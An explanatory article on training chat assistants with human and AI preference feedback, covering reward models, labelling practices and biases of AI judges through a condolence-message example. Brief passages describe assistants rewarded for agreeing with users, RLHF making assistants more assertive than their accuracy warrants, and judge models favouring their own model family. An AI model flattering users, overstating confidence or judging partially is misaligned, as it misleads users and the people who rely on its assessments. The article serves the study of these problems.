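# Human and AI feedback on tone, depth and cultural fit in training helpful assistants

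## How preferences and critiques shape a helpful assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Without further training, the model may answer a request for advice with more requests of the same kind, because lists of requests are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further to be helpful, and much of this training relies on judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make these judgements and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model makes them.

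The method in its familiar form dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then used those answers and rankings to retrain GPT-3. The contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the retrained model's answers 85% of the time.

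Tone, depth, format and cultural fit are harder to check than arithmetic, and choosing between human and AI judges is hardest for these qualities.

### One request, from prompt to trained assistant

Suppose a user writes that a colleague's father died last week and asks for help with a condolence message.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Somebody writes a good answer to a request, such as one for a condolence message, and training raises the probability that the model produces those words after that request. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with answers that contractors wrote. According to the publisher Manning's summary of a textbook chapter on synthetic data, answers from stronger models have since largely replaced human-written ones. After this stage, the model can produce a condolence message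 but has no signal yet about which of many passable messages is better.

The developers have the assistant write two answers to a request for help with a message to a colleague whose father has died. Answer A is a three-sentence message, ready to send, in which the writer says they are sorry about the colleague's father, will take Thursday's client call, and don't expect a reply. Answer B opens with a paragraph on why such messages are hard to write, then lists five drafts, from formal to intimate, and ends with advice on what to avoid. One of the drafts says that the father is in a better place. A judge reads both answers and picks A, though plenty of reasonable people would have picked B. The record of the judge's choice is a preference label.

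Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be poor. Some labellers also rate how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced this rating to a win or loss before training on it. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

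The labels then train a reward model, a version of the language model whose last layer puts out a single number, the score of an answer, instead of a next word. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the usual link between scores and choices, which is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. If 70% of judges prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and if 90% do, it is about 2.2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so with 70 votes for A and 30 for B, the best fit is the same gap of about 0.85. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding ten points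 to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set zero, by convention, at the average score of their contractors' own example answers.

Seventy of a hundred judges may love answer A while thirty find it cold, or all hundred may think the two answers nearly equal and choose A seven times in ten. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 in both cases, so in the first it represents a split between two kinds of user as a mild preference that everyone shares.

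Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody labels these answers; Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human judgement attached. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point, and what training tries to raise is

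r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the assistant gives that answer now, π_SFT is the probability that it gave the same answer after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which only weakly holds the assistant to its starting behaviour. Xiao and Zhu show that, at the theoretical end point of this kind of training, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β were 1, a reward gap of 0.85 would multiply the odds of A over B by 7/3, so an assistant that started with no preference would end up split 70 to 30, like the judges. With β at 0.02, the same gap multiplies the odds by e^42, which is more than a billion billion. A real training run stops well short of that limit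 but moves in the same direction, so a preference held by 70% of judges can become the way the assistant answers almost everybody.

Some developers now use a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and has the same theoretical optimum, so the point about majorities still applies.

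### Four qualities without an answer key

The two condolence answers differ in tone, depth, format and cultural fit. Tone is an answer's warmth, formality, confidence and directness. A is warm and plain, while B sounds like a patient instructor. Depth is how much relevant explanation and reasoning an answer gives. B has more of it because it explains what to avoid, but spreading its sympathy over four paragraphs would have made it longer and no deeper. Format is the layout. A is a finished message, while B is a bulleted list of drafts to choose from. Cultural fit is how well an answer suits the norms and expectations of the user's community. The line about a better place will comfort some families and grate on others, and A's quick turn to Thursday's call would seem brusque in some offices.

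Tone, depth and cultural fit were part of "helpful" from early on. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors in the final evaluation of InstructGPT that a helpful answer uses clear language, does not ramble, and is sensitive to internationality, so that "football", for example, is not taken to mean the American game. As a rule of thumb for borderline cases, they suggested asking which answer one would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

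A program can check some requests, such as Lambert's example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. If a user asks for a warm condolence message to a colleague in under sixty words, a program can count the words, but no program can settle whether the message is warm. More facts would help only up to a point. Whether the message is warm or curt depends on how close the two colleagues are, which the prompt leaves out. The user knows this but is usually not the judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had to guess, from the prompt alone, what its author had wanted.

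People also disagree about which answer is better. Two of their contractors, judging the same pair of answers, agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure covers every kind of request and every reason for preferring an answer, so it does not measure agreement on tone separately. This disagreement limits what a reward model can learn. Theirs predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, which is about as well as one contractor predicts another. One person's preferences can also change. Lambert's slides for the same textbook, RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, list ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score: they drift during labelling, they depend on how the question is framed, and they have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one.

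### What a critique adds to a label

A preference label records which answer someone preferred, but not why. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. It attributed most choices to two reasons. Clarity was a reason for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. Organisation, the category closest to format, was a reason for 2.9%, and a category that includes tone for 1.3%.

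These results don't show that people care little about tone. The data were in English and leaned towards technical questions, where tone rarely decides which answer people prefer, and a model guessed the reasons for people's choices. Fifty human raters who checked a sample did pick the guessed reason more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained on general comparisons probably gets few that are decided by tone, and in those few it has to separate tone from clarity and everything else. Knowing the reasons for people's choices helps. When Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model only on choices that conciseness seemed to explain, its answers became about 60% shorter.

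A critique is a written assessment, by a person or a model, that gives the reason directly by naming an answer's faults or merits. A critic of answer B might write that the advice makes the message hard to find and that one draft assumes the family is religious.

A model can use such a critique to revise answer B, writing a new version with two drafts instead of five and without the better place. The new version can then serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, or as the preferred answer in a new pair with the old one. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses what Zhao (2026), in *Lecture 18*, calls a "critique-revise loop", in which the model criticises its own answer against a written principle, rewrites it, and trains on the result.

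Critiques can also justify a label. Xiao and Zhu suggest showing a judge model (a language model prompted to compare or score answers) a worked example of why one response is better than another, which might improve its labels. A generative reward model is designed to write out its reasoning before each verdict. In both cases, only the verdict is used to train the assistant, so the reasoning affects the user only if it changes the verdict.

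The third route is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. For the condolence message, the criteria might be that the text mentions the father, avoids telling the colleague how to feel, and can be sent as it stands. The total score serves as the reward. Manning's outline of the same textbook lists rubrics among the current training methods. A rubric makes each judgement narrower and easier to check, but it still depends on taste, because somebody decided that an answer earns a point for being ready to send and not for offering a choice of drafts.

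A critique carries more information than a label, but Lambert notes that written feedback requires a more complicated collection process. The reasons given in a critique may also be wrong. A judge who likes a message because it is short can sincerely write that it is heartfelt, and a revision that follows this critique will add feeling to a message that was good because it was short.

### A common view of which judge suits which task

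The judge in this pipeline doesn't have to be a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does, while leaving the later steps unchanged. Cost is the main motive. Lambert says the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

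Xiao and Zhu express the common view that AI feedback is "more suited to well-defined tasks where objective performance metrics are available", while human feedback is better for tasks that require a grasp of subtle or subjective context. A table in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly rates human feedback high on nuance, including cultural nuance, and describes AI feedback as limited by the labelling model.

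This sounds sensible and may be right, but Xiao and Zhu offer no experiment to support it, and their own example of an AI label fits it poorly. In the example, a customer asks about a late parcel, and the model picks a reply that apologises over one that tells the customer not to stress. That is a judgement of tone, though an easy one. A more serious problem is that where an objective metric exists, a program can often apply it, and developers need no judge, human or artificial. If AI feedback were good only for such tasks, there would be little reason to collect it.

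A rival rule of thumb, from Manning's chapter summary, is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, so a judge model biased towards bulleted lists will reward them in every condolence message it scores. Yet bias can only be measured against a particular group of people whose judgements count as the standard. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey on their background, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Their sense of a proper condolence message may differ from that of people in an office in Warsaw or Lagos.

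If the textbook claim is right, judge models should agree with people less on criteria like "warm" than on criteria like "under sixty words". This drop should be larger than the drop in agreement among people, since no judge can match people who disagree with each other. People should also like an assistant's condolence messages less if it learned from AI labels rather than human labels.

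## Collecting preference labels from people

Testing that claim requires comparing AI labels with human labels, and human labels vary with how developers collect them. Developers choose whom to ask, what to tell them, whether to request rankings, ratings or edits, and how many people judge each pair. They rarely publish these choices. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

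### Who labels

A developer can hire crowd workers by the task, contract trained labellers through a vendor, or ask the people who use the product. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA used two vendors, which recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions to compare over 40,000 pairs of answers. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. The requirements were lowest for general prompts, which would include a request for a condolence message. A stricter requirement would be hard to define, since no degree shows that someone judges tone well.

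Even experts may not share a single standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) documents disagreements among mental-health experts that come from different clinical philosophies. If one clinician wants an answer to comfort the user and another wants it to challenge them, the average of their scores reflects neither view.

Preference labels can also depend on the vendor. Scale AI's labellers, who handled the English prompts, tended to call one answer plainly "better", while Translated's, who handled the other languages, tended to give ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains people, deliberately or not, to judge more firmly, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. The same difference in warmth might therefore receive a stronger preference rating in English than in French.

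Users know what they wanted from a prompt and can best tell whether an answer suits the occasion, while hired labellers have to guess. Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better, and many collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them.

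### What labellers are told to look for

Wang and colleagues published their full instructions, which is rare. Labellers rated every answer on five scales: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. No scale measured tone, but labellers could account for it under clarity, if an answer changed style without reason, or under helpfulness, which covered any quality the other scales missed.

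Labellers comparing two answers gave priority to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They could use length and complexity only to decide between answers that tied on everything else, and if the two still seemed equal, they had to slightly prefer the shorter one. A labeller who finds both condolence answers correct and clear, and can't choose between them, must slightly prefer A, the three-sentence message, because it is shorter. That label may be identical to one from somebody who found A a little warmer.

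The instructions also excluded many of the conversations in which tone matters most. Labellers had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, including, for example, a user asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. There are good safety reasons for leaving these out of a public dataset, but a reward model trained on the rest will have few examples to learn from of how to talk to someone in distress.

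Each labeller justified the choice in a sentence or two. By a rough keyword count, 49.4% of the justifications mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned clarity or layout, and 31.2% mentioned length or detail. The count had no category for tone. For code, the share that mentioned length or detail rose to 38%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the instructions for code asked labellers to check that the answer contained enough explanatory comments. If so, leaving tone out of the instructions probably makes labellers pay less attention to it.

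### What people notice, and what confidence hides

A person's reaction is direct evidence about tone. Someone who has lost a parent can report that the line in answer B about a better place grates, even if nobody had listed religious consolation as a possible fault. A judge model can predict such a reaction, but it has not been bereaved itself. Collection rules can reduce this advantage of human labellers. Wang and colleagues told labellers to avoid first-person statements and to open every justification with a set phrase, which leaves little room to write "this would have upset me".

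The same sensitivity distorts people's judgments of accuracy, because a confident answer feels like a correct one. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the best-known evidence, from two experiments with crowd workers on Prolific. In the first, one group checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

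Hosking and colleagues also showed the workers texts written for a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression, which affected their answers to every question. Workers who are asked separately about qualities such as accuracy and tone may therefore not judge each one independently.

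In the second experiment, the three researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match.

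The "experts" in the experiment were the researchers themselves, who concede that their labels weren't strictly unbiased, and the models are now old. The researchers also suggest that RLHF makes assistants more assertive than their quality justifies. They call this finding preliminary, and it rests on a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 with models from Cohere that also differed in other ways.

Related work supports the main finding, though it seems no one has directly repeated the study with people and current models. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues from the same year, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judge models. Making one answer sound more confident shifted the probability of the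 judges' verdicts by 0.04 to 0.11 with a baseline prompting method, and by at most 0.02 with the most resistant method tested. Replacing people with models therefore doesn't remove the problem, but a better method can reduce it. For human labelling, Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated labellers. Wang and colleagues let their labellers check facts with a search engine, which should also help because errors are harder to notice than confidence.

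### Rating one answer or ranking two

A labeller can rate answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 7, or compare two and pick the better one. The two methods often rank the same answers differently, though they should agree. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had a small assistant called Alpaca write five answers to each of several thousand requests. People and the model GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated single answers and, separately, compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned the ratings into implied choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked these against the direct choices in 500 pairs for people and 42,000 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

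| Ratings and direct comparison gave | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| a tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats contradicted each other in almost 60% of cases. Most of these contradictions were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a narrow winner, but agreement was still poor. Given how often people chose each verdict, two unrelated sets of judgements would have matched in about 33% of pairs. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), is about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

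Ordinary disagreement between people may explain part of this. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. But the feedback format also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers singly marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

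The contradictions were most common where the answers seemed close in quality, as two competent condolence messages usually are. Ratings can easily miss small differences. People gave both answers the same rating in 40.8% of pairs but called a tie in only 30.9% when they saw the two together. Someone might rate a warm message and a slightly stiff one both 6, then immediately pick the warm one when shown both together.

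The format also affects whether training appears to have worked. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the selected answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the rankings-based model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-based model's picks won 39.2%, against 33.9% for Alpaca without selection. When people rated the answers instead, the rankings-based model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5 for the ratings-based model. A developer who collects rankings and then tests with rankings may overestimate the improvement.

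### How much better is better?

Ranking captures small differences between answers, but it counts large and small differences equally. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous mistake in medical advice, while a second leaves the mistake in but gives slightly more graceful answers to two other requests. The second model wins two to one in pairwise labels, even though most people would prefer the first.

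Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only pairwise choices can always find the model a developer would prefer. To see why, suppose two developers agree on which answer is better for every request, but one cares most about a medical question and the other about a condolence message. Their pairwise labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model. If there are two available models and each does better on a different one of these requests, the chosen model is wrong for one of the developers.

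The Bradley-Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose an answer, which doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everybody would choose a message without a spelling mistake over one with a mistake, and safe medical advice over advice that could injure them, so the formula would give the two improvements similar scores. Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

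Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers valued more than 25,000 pairs this way, and reported that it took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

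They then trained one model on these amounts and another on the plain choices. On new pairs, the first model chose the better answer 51.6% of the time and the second 51.1%. When they weighted each pair by what labellers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort the pairs by whether the answers differed in substance or in style. The model trained on amounts did slightly better than the other on substance (47.2% against 44.8%) but much worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%).

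Whitfill and Slocum count this as a success because less of the training effort went into polish. They are probably right for a question about data structures, but tone is most of what the user wants in a condolence message, and a labeller who values a stranger's message in imaginary money may set the value too low. Graded labels make the trade-off between tone and accuracy explicit, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

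Wang and colleagues used a simpler scale, with three strengths of preference in each direction. Their instructions reserved the weakest, "slightly better", for minor differences and matters of personal preference, so a labeller who follows them will often choose it when responses differ in tone. Whitfill and Slocum object to such scales because the steps are only labels, and "much better" need not be worth three times as much as "slightly better".

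### Written criticism and edits

Written feedback lets labellers name faults that no rating scale covers. For *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback from more than 7,000 people on about 80,000 answers. Each piece of feedback was 50 to 250 words long, and different people then edited the answers to match it.

At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues note that deleting text is less work than writing it. They had the faulty edits redone and used each old and new version as a pair to teach a model what a good edit looks like.

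Editing is the most direct way for a person to correct tone, because the editor can write a warmer sentence, but it also exposes the assistant most to one person's taste. Having one person write the criticism and another make the edits limits this, but the editor can then only act on faults that somebody has written down. Wang and colleagues also did not send an answer for editing if most labellers had found it perfectly helpful, so a condolence message that reads well to most people but offends a few would usually go unedited.

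### How many people judge each pair

Using several labellers should reduce the influence of any one of them, but the result depends on how researchers handle their disagreements. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to each other. If those three still differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair because it was too subjective or somebody had missed something important.

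Suppose five people compare the condolence answers and give scores of −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2. The filter keeps the first three, whose average rounds to −2, so the final label is that A is better. The label doesn't record that two of the five preferred B, so the reward model's training data leaves out the disagreement.

The dataset's agreement figure, a kappa of 0.89, is very high. Wang and colleagues attribute this to careful recruitment and quality control, but also to the removal of outliers and contested pairs. The figure therefore can't show how far people agree about tone, because the filter alters or removes pairs on which they sharply disagree. The version of kappa they used also penalizes small disagreements only lightly.

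Wang and colleagues inspected outliers and found that a lone dissenter was usually wrong. It is fair to ask who is right about a factual error, but someone who dissents on tone may be a different kind of reader. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that even a method that collects diverse views loses them if it then selects one acceptable answer as the target. It also cites work by Ali and colleagues (2026) in which the rating scale and the handling of disagreement changed how the trained model behaved.

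Individual labellers are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets in which the same person scored answers to similar prompts, and counts a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. Such gaps were routine for the typical labeller, not limited to a few careless people. Some may be reasonable, since a condolence message to a friend and one to a manager are similar prompts that call for different answers. But one score from one person is weak evidence of a settled preference, and the obvious check is to ask more people or ask the same person twice.

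### Labellers who consult a chatbot

Crowd workers who are asked for their own judgement may use a language model to produce it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. These figures concern writing, so they apply most directly to critiques and edits. Choosing between A and B takes less effort, so workers have less reason to use a model for it.

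Labellers who let a chatbot choose for them are also harder to catch than those who use one to write. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) explains that software for detecting machine-written text can't be used when the response is only a choice. It proposes rewarding labellers for information in their choices that language models' labels don't already supply. This is a sensible defence against copying, but a labeller who honestly shares a model's taste in condolence messages could earn little. Wang and colleagues banned labellers from using chatbots, and their vendors took measures to enforce the ban.

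Some developers show labellers a model's suggestion and ask them to approve or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers scored models against these assisted labels instead of independent human ones, scores on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore worth checking whether people saw a model's answer first before trusting a report that a judge model agrees with them about tone.

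## Producing AI labels and critiques and testing them against people

Developers can also get preference labels directly from a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a full method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In their tests on summaries and helpful dialogue, people liked assistants trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. They estimate that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

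### From two answers to a label

Their judge was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model not specially trained for judging. The procedure would work as follows for the two condolence answers.

1. The prompt opens with instructions. A short version simply asks which answer is better, and a detailed version resembles the guidelines that human labellers get.
2. A few worked examples can follow, each with a request, two answers and the correct label.
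3. Next come the user's request and the two answers, with A as number 1 and B as number 2.
4. The prompt asks which answer is better and why, and the model writes a critique.
5. The developer adds the critique to the prompt and ends it with "Preferred Response=". The next token (a word or part of a word) should now be "1" or "2". The developer reads off the probability of each and divides both by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
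6. The developer repeats the process with B first and A second, then averages the two results.

Suppose that in the first run, where A is number 1, "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. A's share is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. In the second run A is number 2, and its share is 0.55. Averaging the two shares gives a final label of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, and the reward model trains on that split.

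This split measures how strongly one model leans towards A. The method does not ensure that the split matches the share of people who would prefer A.

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels from eleven prompts with existing human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, labels produced with short instructions alone matched the human choice in 76.1% of pairs. Adding written reasoning raised this to 77.5%, and also using detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. On helpful dialogue, the best prompt reached only 69.1%, and detailed instructions didn't help. Worked examples mostly lowered agreement on these two tasks, and adding eight cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

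The size of the judge mattered much more than the prompt. The smallest version of PaLM 2 matched people on 62.7% of the summaries, and the largest matched them on 78.0%. A developer who wants better labels should probably try a larger judge before rewriting the prompt.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Lee and colleagues also used the judge in place of a reward model. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, the developer reads off the probability of each score, and the reward is the probability-weighted mean:

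s(y|x) = 1 · P(1|y, x) + 2 · P(2|y, x) + … + 10 · P(10|y, x)

Here P(i|y, x) is the probability that the model gives score i to answer y for prompt x. Lee and colleagues then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the judge gives one condolence message a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.3, for a mean of 7.1. For a slightly stiffer message, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for a mean of 6.7. The most likely score is 7 for both messages, so a developer who used only that score would record a tie.

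Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of an AI judge's distribution of verdicts was more accurate than its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and test sets. On one test set, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean identified the preferred answer in 72% of those ties.

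Written reasoning often makes such scores worse. Once a model has argued for a 7, most of the probability tends to land on 7, and small differences disappear. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean score, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. This is consistent with the PaLM 2 results, because PaLM 2 chose between two answers instead of scoring them. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning usually helped with direct choices, although GPT-4o did better without it on one of the two test sets.

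Reading only the first token of a judge's score can give the wrong number. The judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) scored answers from 0 to 100 but produced one digit at a time, so this method would have turned an 85 into an 8 without raising an error. Wang, Zhang and Choi used a scale from 1 to 9 in their main comparison, which avoids this problem because every score is a single digit.

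### How practice has changed

Many developers can't follow the recipe exactly because they can't see the probabilities. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers in March and April 2026, and most of those providers didn't expose the probabilities. A provider that does may show them for only the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines one commercial service that returns the top 20. The paper also adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict, since a model may split the probability of "yes" between several spellings.

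Without probabilities, each run produces only a winner, so researchers often repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order and use the second run to filter out inconsistent verdicts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares question-answering systems, counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. Developers also train models specifically to judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes training that rewards a judge for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

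### Position bias

These precautions are needed because judge models often favour an answer for its position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. The largest usually favoured the first position and the smallest favoured the second, so no single correction works for every model.

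Position bias persists, but its size varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the newer models might do better with it on.

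A model that does well on one kind of text may not do well on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that test, which used general conversations. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, its verdict changed with the order of the texts in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever text came second.

Asking a judge the same question again won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, yet its repeat reliability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

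Tone is probably hard for AI judges, because position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models to judge advice on personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a bullied younger brother begs you not to tell your parents. When the order of the answers was swapped, the judges kept their verdict 49% of the time on average, about the same as if they had tossed a coin for each verdict. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus, did so 75% of the time. These models are old, but the task is closer to judging a condolence message than most tests of AI judges are.

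Averaging the judge's scores over both orders removes its bias towards one position, but the average doesn't show which answer is better if the judge went by position alone. For example, if the judge gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first, A gets 0.95 and then 0.05, which averages to 0.5. Counting only consistent wins discards pairs that are likely to be close, so the reward model may be trained on fewer cases in which only tone separates the answers.

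Scoring answers one at a time removes the effect of answer order, but other order effects remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how scores depend on the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores and criteria. Its remedy is to run the judge on several orderings, chosen so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Preference for machine-written text and for the judge's own family

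An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and asked which product to choose. GPT-4 chose the one with the machine-written description 88% of the time, while human research assistants preferred that description 28% of the time.

The comparison with people is essential because a model may simply write better than they do. When Laurito and colleagues tested abstracts of scientific papers, GPT-4 chose its own 77% of the time, but people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the researchers call this result inconclusive. The samples of human choices were small, and both models and people may have changed since.

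Position bias can also hide this preference for machine-written text. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written one in 90% of the remaining cases. When each pair is shown in both orders, the judge picks the machine-written text only 58% of the time.

Measuring whether a judge favors its own family of models requires a similar baseline. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the win rate that other judges give a family from the win rate that the family's own judge gives it. The difference was +3.8 percentage points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, which means the Qwen judge gave its own family a lower win rate than the other judges did.

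Other recent results are just as mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on the same answers, removed the effects shared with other judges, and found no significant family preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, which put its own answer first in fewer than 1% of cases.

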